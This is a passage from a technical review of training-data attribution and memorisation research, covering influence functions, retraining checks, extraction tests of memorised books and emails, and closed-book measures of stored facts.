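Chang and colleagues tested the rankings on 5,415 facts, with prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. They also tried Gecko, which compares the meanings of texts. A separate language model judged which passages supported each fact.

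| | BM25 | Gecko | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reciprocal rank of the first supporting passage | 0.687 | 0.636 | 0.338 |
| Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | 84.5% | 82.6% | 51.5% |
| Average rise in the answer's probability after training on a top-ten passage | 0.83% | 0.54% | 2.11% |

The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first passage that supports the fact. For the last row, Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. BM25 was clearly better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability about two and a half times as much as BM25's did.

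This is the difference between corroborative and contributive attribution, but the second half of the result needs careful interpretation because one more training step measures what a passage can still teach a finished model. If the model learned the fact from a passage early in training, another step on that passage may have little effect. In a separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 per cent, compared with 0.90 per cent for sentences selected with TrackStar. This difference does not show that the model originally learned less from the sentences that state the fact.

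The test also resembles the method, since a training step moves the weights along a gradient and TrackStar compares gradients. This does not automatically give gradient methods an advantage, since unscaled gradients raised the probability by only 0.04 per cent on the C4 passages. Chang and colleagues used the extra step because the usual tests, such as the LDS, require retraining on many subsets of the data.

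The Wikipedia test also shows how much the number of candidates matters. TRAK, an earlier gradient method, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when it ranked about 300 candidates per fact, as in previous studies. With all 19.6 million sentences as candidates, its score fell to 0.001.

As the models grew and trained on more tokens, TrackStar's top passages supported the fact more often. Chang and colleagues suggest that more capable models rely more on passages that state a fact. The two kinds of attribution still differed greatly even for the largest model, which answered only 32.4 per cent of the original factual questions correctly.

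Many of the other influential passages were more loosely related to the answer. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name. For a question about a poet's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess. But the top passage for a question about the city where Cadillac was formed described a comedy podcast. Chang and colleagues treat such cases as noise.

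Among 1,592 questions that the model answered incorrectly, at least one of the top ten passages supported the model's answer in 28.5 per cent of cases. Many of these answers were correct alternatives, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais when the expected answer was "comedian". More often, the passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing. In such cases, an auditor would not find a single page that contains the error.

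### Does influence find the fact?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, concluded that influence functions mostly fail. They fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral models with 7 billion weights on small datasets that contained several classes of example. They then checked whether the highest-ranked training example belonged to the same class as the query. For comparison, they ranked examples by how closely the model's internal states matched those for the query. These are the results for Llama-2:

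| Class to find | Best influence method | Similarity of internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 20 out of 40 | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 20 out of 250 | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Sentences with the same emotion | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| The same kind of arithmetic problem | 99.0% | 100% |

Judging influence methods by whether they pick training examples of the same class favours similarity. A sentence that expresses anger could help a model recognise joy by contrast, but picking it would count as a mistake. The harmful examples provide stronger evidence. Fine-tuning on them raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2 fulfilled from 0.24 to 90.95 per cent, while fine-tuning on harmless examples left it at 0.48 per cent. The harmful examples as a group therefore caused the behaviour. Yet when one fine-tuned model explained how to commit insider trading, an influence method ranked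 a text about recycling paper as the most influential.

Li and colleagues attribute the failures to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the definition of influence itself, because a change in the weights need not change the model's output. They did not retrain models without the top-ranked examples, so they did not measure how much those examples mattered.

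Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to establish what an influence method should find. They trained one small model on a whole corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences relevant to a particular fact or grammatical rule. If only the first model passed a test of that fact or rule, they had reason to think it had learned the answer from the removed sentences. They then counted how many of the ten sentences ranked most influential were among those removed.

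For facts, the group was every sentence they could find that named both parts, such as "Warsaw" and "Poland". If either part was rare enough, they also removed sentences that named it alone. The full model trained on Wikipedia had learned about 660 of 3,221 facts with enough support in the corpus, and 261 of these failed the test after filtering. The rest still passed, perhaps because the filter missed some sentences or the model could guess the answer from other clues.

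For the facts that passed this check, at most 26 per cent of the ten most influential sentences named both parts of the fact, and at most 35 per cent did in a second corpus. Results for grammar were higher but uneven, with up to 86 per cent for sentences such as "There are few cars" and only 30 per cent for reflexives such as "himself". BM25 scored perfectly on reflexives because the word itself identifies them.

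One influence method, K-FAC, approximates the Hessian separately for each layer. Among its top ten sentences for the Wikipedia facts, 66 per cent named only one part of the fact and 19 per cent named both. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22 per cent, overlapping with the other groups. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to the scaling of gradients, which gives a large weight to a single name in a very short text. So the method mostly found features that accompany the fact, such as the name of the answer.

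These features may still have helped the model. For common names, the filtered corpus kept sentences with only one part of the fact, and the second model still failed. Those sentences were therefore not enough on their own, but the full model could have needed them together with the sentences that state the fact, as in the joint-need case. For rare names, filtering removed both kinds of sentence, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs may explain why the second model failed on some facts.

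Part of the problem may be measuring influence on one exact answer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that this favours training texts with similar wording. They instead measure each training example's influence on a direction in the model's internal states that represents a trait, such as "evil". This suits broad behaviour better than single facts, because someone has to define the trait before the search begins.

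### Checking the estimates by retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested their rankings by removing the highest-ranked examples and fine-tuning again. Half of the examples in their datasets contained faults such as bad medical advice or insecure code. In every setting, the removal substantially lowered the trait in the new model, including when ordinary influence functions produced the ranking. This is compatible with the poor results for Llama-2, where influence methods failed when harmful examples were rare but did well when they made up half of the data. Simply comparing internal states with the trait's direction was often competitive and took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for influence functions.

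*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive check, and it concerns grammar. The researchers trained five models with 67 million weights on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical phenomena, such as the agreement between a subject and its verb. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that contain it and selected the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus. They call these selected sentences indirect evidence.

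They then retrained each model without those sentences, using the same starting weights and the same order for the remaining data. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than the control did for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The additional drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

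Removing the evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, and on another phenomenon by 0.3 points. The selected sentences therefore helped mainly with their own phenomenon. They also mattered more than sentences chosen by BM25, so shared vocabulary does not explain the result.

Removing indirect evidence had a larger effect than removing 60,000 sentences that contain the phenomenon itself. Dai and colleagues could make this comparison for only five phenomena, and they removed 13 to 87 per cent of the direct sentences. The remaining sentences may have made up for the loss, as an unmasked copy of a fact does in a context, so the result does not show that direct evidence is unimportant.

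Retraining confirms that the method can select a group of sentences with a real joint effect, but not that any one sentence's score is correct. Dai and colleagues state that their check does not show whether the scores predict the size of an effect. They also warn that influence functions may miss redundant sentences, which matter only when all of them are removed. The largest drops generally occurred for phenomena that the models had barely learned, so a developer should not expect equally large effects for well-established knowledge.

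The computing time required limits how often anyone can repeat such a check. Dai and colleagues trained 275 models, which took about 5,700 hours on H100 processors. Computing the influence scores took 190 hours on a slower type of processor. An auditor of a much larger model could compute the scores more easily than train the models needed to check them.

### Training examples and neurons as explanations

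Influence estimates explain a prediction by identifying training examples, while neuron attribution identifies the parts of the network that mattered most for it. Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared the two in *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, using three models with 125 to 560 million weights that they had fine-tuned for fact-checking, common-sense questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

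To compare neuron attribution with influential training examples, the researchers converted each explanation into the other's form. They used the attributed neurons to find training examples that relied on the same neurons as the test question, and they took the most important neuron for each influential training example. The two lists of examples overlapped very little. The two lists of neurons overlapped strongly, but neuron attribution also found many neurons that the influential examples did not reveal. Augenstein concludes that the methods give different explanations of which knowledge is responsible for a prediction.

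Influence functions often selected nearly the same examples for every question. For BLOOM, the largest model, the researchers pooled the ten most influential examples for each test item in the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The pool contained only 30 different examples out of 10,000, compared with 1,776 when they selected examples by their neurons. For the smallest model on common-sense questions, however, influence functions selected more different examples than the neuron method did, 2,017 compared with 325.

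The repetition may have occurred because Yu and colleagues computed gradients only for the final classification layer, to save computation. Earlier work had found that gradients from this layer alone give similar results to gradients from the whole model. But Augenstein warns that attribution based on only part of a model can produce contradictory findings.

The researchers' tests do not settle which explanation is better. A model fine-tuned on the most influential examples did no better than one fine-tuned on the same number of random examples, which Augenstein attributes to the influential examples being too alike. Keeping only the most important neuron active preserved 65 to 89 per cent of predictions, but keeping a random neuron did about as well. Switching off the 100 most important neurons changed nearly a third of the fact-checking predictions in two models, and less than 6 per cent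 of predictions in the other seven combinations of model and task. Much of what these models used may therefore lie outside the neurons examined, possibly in the attention weights, as Augenstein suggests.

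## Extraction tests compared with counterfactual memorisation

An extraction test checks whether the finished model can reproduce a known text. Unlike influence estimation, it doesn't involve searching the training data for the causes of an answer. It also needs no retraining, so an auditor who has only the model and the text can run it.

### From one attempt to many

Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, quote a definition by Nicholas Carlini and co-authors, which says that a training text is extractable if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. In the usual test, however, often called discoverable extraction, the experimenter has the text and splits it into a prefix and a suffix, usually of 50 tokens each. The experimenter then gives the model the prefix and checks whether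 it continues with the exact suffix.

Most experimenters use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so an extraction test can fail because the model ranked a single correct token second. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example in which Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first at 49 of 50 positions and second at the other. Greedy decoding took the wrong token there, and the rest of the text diverged. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step instead gave a 16.2 per cent chance of producing the exact suffix.

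Hayes and colleagues therefore define a graded version. A text is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if the chance that at least one of n attempts reproduces the suffix is p or more. If q is the chance in a single attempt, the condition is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p

If q, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is 1 per cent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent. Raising it to 90 per cent takes 230 attempts. The experimenter doesn't have to make these attempts, because running the model once over the known text gives the probability of each token, and their product is q.

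In a test of Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 Enron emails from its training data, greedy decoding extracted 1.3 per cent of the emails, while sampling with unlimited attempts extracted 9.04 per cent. But when an email counted as extracted only if it had at least a 50 per cent chance of being produced, sampling needed more than 17 attempts per email to approach the greedy rate. The greedy test therefore understates how much a persistent user could extract and overstates how much someone who asks once or twice is likely to see. It can also rank models wrongly. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but a lower rate under sampling for any number of attempts.

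With enough attempts, a model might produce a text by luck. To check this, Hayes and colleagues ran the test on 10,000 emails from another collection, which they treat as unseen. They found that 0.3 per cent of these emails had at least a 90 per cent chance of being produced within 500,000 attempts, compared with 4.4 per cent of the Enron emails. The difference is large, but the two collections may also differ in how predictable their emails are.

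### Separating memory from predictability

If a model gives each token in a sequence a probability of 0.9, it produces a ten-token sequence 35 per cent of the time, but a 50-token sequence only 0.5 per cent of the time. Short matches are therefore weak evidence of memorisation. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the field's usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A shorter match may be a common phrase, or the prompt may have revealed the text.

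Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often short matches falsely suggest memorisation. They used OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage from that data, the model reproduced the next ten tokens 7.54 per cent of the time. For similar passages written after its training, the rate was about 1.8 per cent. Predictability alone would therefore account for about 24 per cent of the apparent extractions.

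The same comparison gives a test for a single passage. The experimenter chooses N control passages that the model cannot have seen but that match the tested passage in source, format and length, and scores all of them in the same way:

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If 4 of 999 controls score at least as high as the tested passage, the p-value is 0.005. The test also works when the prompt contains the answer. A chatbot told to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not it saw the sentence in training, so the controls score as high as the training text and the test gives no evidence of memorisation. The result is reliable only if the controls were absent from the training data and are otherwise similar to the tested passage. Even if the p-value is high, the model may have memorised the passage, since another prompt might reveal it.

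### Books in open-weight models

Average extraction rates can hide large differences between texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, estimate that Llama 3.1 70B memorised only about 0.6 per cent of sequences from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. They then tested 14 models with published weights on individual books. They chose 100 books at random and another 100 deliberately, including popular titles and works by authors who had sued Meta.

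They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, and at each position computed the probability of the last 50 tokens (the suffix) given the first 50. They counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average of about 87 per cent per token. Coverage is the share of the book's characters that lie in at least one extracted suffix. The table shows how coverage falls under stricter thresholds for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta. All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both books.

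| Model and book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

At the basic threshold of 0.1 per cent, Llama 3.1 70B covered about 96 per cent of *Harry Potter* and 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*. Two other models of similar size covered only 3.9 and 5.8 per cent of *The Alchemist*. Even with Llama 3.1 70B, coverage was below 2 per cent for most of the 200 books. A book's presence in the training data is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can reproduce it.

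High coverage doesn't mean that the model can generate the whole book in one run, because each window starts from 50 tokens of the true text. Llama 3.1 70B did generate a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages of *Harry Potter* from the first few words of the first chapter, but Cooper and colleagues say that this case doesn't represent most of the other books they tested.

Coverage also depends on prefix length. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, it rose from 12.5 per cent with 50 tokens to nearly 80 per cent with 800. To see whether a longer prefix makes any text predictable, Cooper and colleagues tested four books published in 2025, after the Llama models' training. Only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold. In one of those books, no other sequence had a probability above 10⁻¹⁵, so the 0.1 per cent threshold is very conservative.

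Two later studies of open models show how much an exact match at that threshold leaves out. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, also count continuations that differ from the true suffix by up to five token edits. There are far too many such variants to check, so the method follows the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and adds up the probabilities of the final ones that are close enough. The sum is a lower bound, because the search can miss some variants. These are the results for OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia sequences from its training data:

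| | Exact suffix | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The rates for articles written after the model's training stayed near zero. With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 sequences from *The Great Gatsby* passed the threshold only when small differences were allowed. Of these, 1,289 could not have been matched exactly under the sampling rule. In one case, the only difference was a space after a dash, and the variant had a probability of 0.78.

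*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* instead lowers the threshold. Cooper and colleagues compared books from the training data with similar unseen books and found that a 50-token suffix with a probability between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹ could be too probable to explain without memorisation by Llama 3.1 70B. Even at the upper end of that range, producing the suffix would take around 10²¹ attempts, so no user would ever see it. They therefore propose calling a text extractable only if it passes the comparison and the model is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

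### Four texts under both definitions

Counterfactual memorisation and the greedy extraction test depend on the same token predictions, because a model reproduces a 50-token suffix exactly only if all 50 predictions are correct. The table applies both definitions to invented figures for four kinds of text, with two versions of the unique odd string. The figures assume that all models trained in the same way perform equally well.

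| Text | Correct tokens with the document in training | Correct tokens without it | Counterfactual memorisation | Exact reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous passage, one copy of thousands | 100% | 100% | 0 | Yes |
| Unique odd string, fully learned | 100% | 10% | 0.90 | Yes |
| Unique odd string, partly learned | 70% | 10% | 0.60 | No |
| Templated notice | 96% | 92% | 0.04 | No |
| Predictable sequence, never in the training data | None to measure | 100% | Undefined | Yes, by prediction |

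A famous passage has a high extraction score because the model has seen it thousands of times. Its counterfactual memorisation is near zero because removing one copy leaves all the others. The same effect produced the correlation of −0.39 with near-duplicates in RealNews. In the book study, Cooper and colleagues ran their test on Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, using *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The few passages that Phi 4 could reproduce were famous quotations, including one from the King James Bible. Extracting a passage from a book therefore doesn't prove that the book itself was in the training data.

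A unique, odd string has high counterfactual memorisation once a model has learned much of it, because nothing else in the training data helps to predict it. Extraction requires the model to have learned the string almost perfectly. In the partly learned case, 15 of the 50 tokens are wrong, so greedy decoding fails. Sampling would hardly help, because even if the model gave every correct token a probability of 0.7, it would produce the exact string only about twice in 100 million attempts.

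The model learns the standard wording of a templated notice from other notices, and the document adds only a few details, such as a date or an amount, so counterfactual memorisation is low, as it was for the notice of share options in RealNews. The extraction score depends on where the suffix falls. If the suffix includes the two details in this example, the model gets them wrong, but if it contains only standard wording, the model may reproduce it exactly. This probably explains why the copyright notices of the 2025 books passed the test.

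A predictable sequence might be a list of whole numbers counting up from 1,001. A capable model can continue the list without having seen it, so the test gives the same result as for the famous passage. This doesn't meet the definition of extraction, because the list isn't in the training data. Counterfactual memorisation is undefined, because there is no document to leave out. If someone added the list to the training data, its score would be near zero. An auditor who doesn't know the training data cannot use the extraction result alone to distinguish the list from the famous passage. Matched controls would help, since the model would continue other unseen lists of numbers just as well.

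Neither property implies the other, since the famous passage is extractable but not counterfactually memorised, and the reverse is true of the partly learned string. An extraction test shows whether this particular model can reproduce the text, which matters to people whose private data or copyrighted work might appear in its output. Counterfactual memorisation shows whether training on this document changed how well models predict its text, which matters to a developer deciding whether deleting it before the next training run would have any effect.

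### A prior-aware score without retraining

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, look for a cheaper way to tell memorised text from common text. A model might continue "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" simply because that placeholder name is common. Their metric, published in February 2026, checks whether the suffix is also probable after other prefixes. They count a prefix p and suffix s from the training data as memorised if both of these conditions hold:

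- P(s | p) > m
- P(s | p) / P(s) > n

P(s | p) is the probability of the suffix after its own prefix, and P(s) is its average probability after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. The threshold n is unrelated to the number of attempts in Hayes and colleagues' definition. In an invented example, two names each have a probability of 0.2 after their own prefixes. If the first has an average probability of 0.05 after random prefixes and the second 0.0001, their ratios are 4 and 2,000, so only the second name is strongly tied to its prefix.

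Tiwari and colleagues estimated P(s) from 5,000 random prefixes. They set m to 0.01 for four-token names and 0.0001 for 50-token suffixes. They set n to the average ratio for texts they considered easy to predict, such as "Thank you for your time and consideration".

Tiwari and colleagues checked the ratio against counterfactual memorisation on 50 prefix–suffix pairs from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each suffix was a name, from common ones such as "United States of America" to a word that occurred only once. For each pair, they retrained a 124-million-weight GPT-2 model without that pair, keeping the name wherever it followed another prefix. The logarithm of the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation, which makes the ratio useful for ranking but leaves about half of the variation in the counterfactual scores unexplained. They describe the experiment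 as a proof of concept.

They then applied the metric to Llama and OPT models with up to 13 billion weights. Between 55 and 90 per cent of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second, and the share was highest for four-token names. About 40 per cent failed in a separate set of sequences that each occur only once in the training data. These results suggest that extraction rates for short suffixes include a lot of common text. They do not show that the model learned nothing from the documents in question, because n is an average over a few chosen phrases and does not guarantee a particular error rate.

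The metric also measures only one kind of predictability. The second half of a list of numbers is very probable after the first half and very improbable after a random web page, so its ratio can be high even if the model has memorised nothing. A famous passage can have a high ratio for the same reason, even though its counterfactual memorisation is near zero. Tiwari and colleagues note that their high-scoring sequences include companies' terms and conditions that appear word for word in several places on the web. The comparison with retraining on WikiText doesn't test such cases, because all its suffixes were names.

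To estimate P(s), an auditor also needs a random sample of the training data, which developers often keep private. Tiwari and colleagues tested only base models, which have had no instruction tuning. They warn that later training changes the kind of text that is likely under the model, so prefixes drawn from the original data could give a biased estimate of P(s) for a chatbot.

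## Closed-book tests of how strongly a fact is stored

A model can often state a fact without being able to recite any document that contains it, so extraction tests miss much of what the weights hold. A closed-book test checks whether the model can state the fact, and it needs no access to the training data. Two measures that take little compute turn the result into a graded score. The first is confidence, measured as the probability of the answer or the share of repeated attempts that produce it. The second is how often the model gives the same answer when the question is reworded.

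### Agreement across paraphrases

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, introduced ParaRel, a collection of 328 fill-in-the-blank sentences for 38 relations, such as a person's place of birth. Each relation has several versions with the same meaning, for example "Seinfeld originally aired on ..." and "Seinfeld premiered on ...". The measure compares the answers in pairs:

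consistency = pairs of versions that receive the same answer / all pairs of versions

Suppose a model answers "NBC" to three versions and "ABC" to a fourth. Three of the six pairs agree, so its consistency for that fact is 0.5.

Elazar and colleagues tested BERT and similar small models, limiting their answers to the possible ones for each relation. The largest standard BERT model gave the same answer in 61.1 per cent of pairs of paraphrases. It got 48.1 per cent of facts right when tested with one standard sentence per relation, but only 29.5 per cent right under every wording. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) extended the test to 45 other languages and found considerably lower consistency than in English.

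High consistency doesn't show that the model has learned a fact. Always giving the most common answer for a relation is perfectly consistent, but it was right only 23.1 per cent of the time. Even when BERT was wrong on every version, its answers agreed in 48.1 per cent of pairs, compared with 65.2 per cent when it was right at least once.

### From highly known to unknown

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, graded facts by how reliably a model produced the correct answer. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, each question with ten different prompts, each containing four randomly chosen examples of the same kind of question with their answers. For each prompt, they recorded the greedy answer and 16 sampled answers, which gave 170 answers per question.

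| Category | Rule | Share of facts | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All ten greedy answers are correct | 24% | 98.0% |
| Maybe known | Some greedy answers are correct | 23% | 67.6% |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers are ever correct | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | No answer is correct | 36% | 1.8% |

The last column supports the grading. The researchers fine-tuned the model on other questions from the same collection, with the same mix of categories, and tested it on questions from each category. They also tried classifying facts by asking the model to judge whether the correct answer was true. When this method and the sampling method classed a similar share of facts as unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered more of the questions that the judgement method had classed as unknown, so the sampling method was better at identifying missing knowledge.

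The "maybe known" category covers facts with anywhere from one to nine correct greedy answers out of ten. Whether a fact counts as "unknown" also depends on the number of attempts. If each sampled answer has a 0.5 per cent chance of being correct, all 160 will be wrong 45 per cent of the time. An auditor can avoid both problems by reporting the two fractions of correct answers and the number of attempts. The ten prompts vary only the examples, not the wording of the question, so the scale does not replace a paraphrase test.

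### Knowledge that the answers do not show

A model may fail all 170 attempts and still hold information about the answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measure knowledge by how often a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one, across all such pairs. The score can come from the model's outputs, such as the probability it gives the answer, or from a probe that reads its internal states. They say the model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks the answers better than any output-based score.

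One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The probabilities ranked the correct candidate higher in only three of them, while the probe did so in all eight.

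The full study used about 1,700 questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. The probe's score was on average 40 per cent higher than the best outside score, ranging from 14 per cent higher for Llama 3 to 57 per cent for Gemma 2. In 7.2 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced a correct answer. The researchers supplied the correct answer in these cases, so the result shows that the model's states help to recognise it, but not that the model could have found it. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent.

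Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, look for the same gap without access to internal states. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counts as encoded if the model usually supplies it after reading the text that precedes it in the article, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. It counts as known if the model usually answers all four closed-book questions about it correctly. Two of these questions ask for the second item in the fact, such as where Oasis played their first show, and two ask for the first item, such as which band played its first show at that venue.

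The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third without writing out reasoning first. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of the facts from rarely visited pages and 99.5 per cent of those from popular pages. Among the encoded facts, however, it recalled only 63.3 per cent of the rare ones and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones.

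The rules create part of the gap, since a fact needs to pass only one of two tests to count as encoded but all four to count as known. If a model had an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each test, 99 per cent of facts would count as encoded and 66 per cent as known, even though the tests were equally difficult. The effect of reasoning is better evidence that the facts are in the weights. In models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that the models had failed to recall, but at most a fifth of the facts that were not encoded.

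*From Storage to Access*, published in August 2026, tries to bring out such facts by training. One model writes short factual statements that might help with a question, and a second model, which stays unchanged, uses them to answer it. The first model earns a reward when the answer is correct. With no retrieved material, this training raised accuracy on one set of questions from 24.2 to 30.0 per cent. The researchers then hid the last item in correct statements that the trained model had written. The trained model, with 7 billion weights, restored 35.2 per cent of the items, while untrained models with up to 72 billion stayed below 27 per cent. But the trained model had an advantage because it had already produced these statements once. It may also have learned some facts from the roughly 14,000 training questions, although models trained on one collection improved on others too.

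A model that fails a closed-book question can sometimes answer it when given the start of the answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on answers with at least two tokens. But the first token is also a hint. Someone who knows only that an Olympic host city starts with "P" might guess Paris. The researchers therefore compared correct starts with incorrect ones of the same type that the model had considered about equally likely. Four models continued the correct start more confidently in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A failed closed-book test is therefore weak evidence that a fact is missing from the weights.

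### The term shared with whole-context scores

A closed-book log-probability is also one half of a context-ablation score. For an answer a, a question q and a context c, the effect of removing the whole context is:

whole-context score = log p(a | q, c) − log p(a | q)

The second term is the closed-book log-probability. In the bridge example, the two terms are log v(CT) and log v(T). Reporting a closed-book score beside a whole-context score therefore provides only these two measurements, and the interaction between context and training is still unknown.

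The shared term also pushes the two scores in opposite directions, so answers with high closed-book scores tend to have low whole-context scores, which makes the scores look as if they confirm each other. If the log-probabilities with and without context had equal variance and were uncorrelated, the correlation between the two scores would still be −1/√2, or about −0.71. If the context made every answer almost certain, the log-probability with context would be close to zero and the correlation would approach −1. Errors also affect both scores. A badly worded prompt that halves the closed-book probability lowers the closed-book score by 0.69 and raises the whole-context score by the same amount.

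The identity is exact only if both measurements use the same answer, the same wording of the question and an empty context. It does not apply to a sentence's leave-one-out score in a long document, because the other sentences stay in place, or to susceptibility scores, which compare with a typical context. An auditor testing whether weakly stored facts depend more on the context could estimate storage from separate prompts, so that the two measurements at least don't share errors. The simplest option is to report the probabilities with and without the context and let readers take the difference.

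### When a confident answer is not a stored fact

Repeated sampling cannot expose an error that a model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that inconsistent errors become much rarer as models grow, while the number of consistent errors stays stable or rises. All four types of error detector it tested performed poorly on the consistent errors. A model's consistency is not evidence that its answer is true. A consistent error still helps in tracing a wrong answer, because it shows that the model can produce the error without the context.

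A correct answer can also be a guess. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have learned where Lindgren was born, or it may be inferring the country from her Swedish-sounding name. Guessing from names works well enough that researchers study it as a separate task. According to *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026), language models have probably learned, for instance, that the ending "-ovich" is typical of Slavic languages.

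Paraphrasing doesn't solve this problem, since the name stays the same in every version of the question. An auditor could instead invent several authors with Swedish-sounding names and ask where they were born. If the model answers "Sweden" with about the same confidence, its answer about Lindgren is no evidence of a stored fact. A wrong guess based on a name may have no single source document that a developer could correct.

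A model may recall a stored fact only when the question takes a particular form. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded when asked in the original direction and 74 per cent when asked in reverse. In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder for any model, so the models could recognise answers that they failed to produce. Rephrasing questions had no significant effect in any of 104 comparisons. That suggests newer models are less sensitive to wording than BERT was, but the comparisons measure performance over many facts and could miss changes in single answers. The language of the question matters far more. Sok and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B answered 37.9 per cent of questions correctly in English and 9.3 per cent in Arabic on one multilingual benchmark.

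Later training can also change the score. In the experiments behind the four-category scale, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on facts it did not know. When they stopped early, it still answered 95.6 per cent of the highly known test questions correctly. When they continued until it had learned all the new facts, this fell to 55.8 per cent, even though the model was not trained on the test questions. They suggest that the model had learned to give answers that were not based on what it knew. If so, the old facts may still have been in the weights, and the closed-book score fell because the model had changed how it answered.

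### Resistance to contrary context

None of these tests shows that a model used its weights when a document was also available. In AttriWiki, passing a closed-book test was enough to show this only because the known names were also deleted from the passages. Without such a step, a model that could have answered alone may still have taken its answer from the document.

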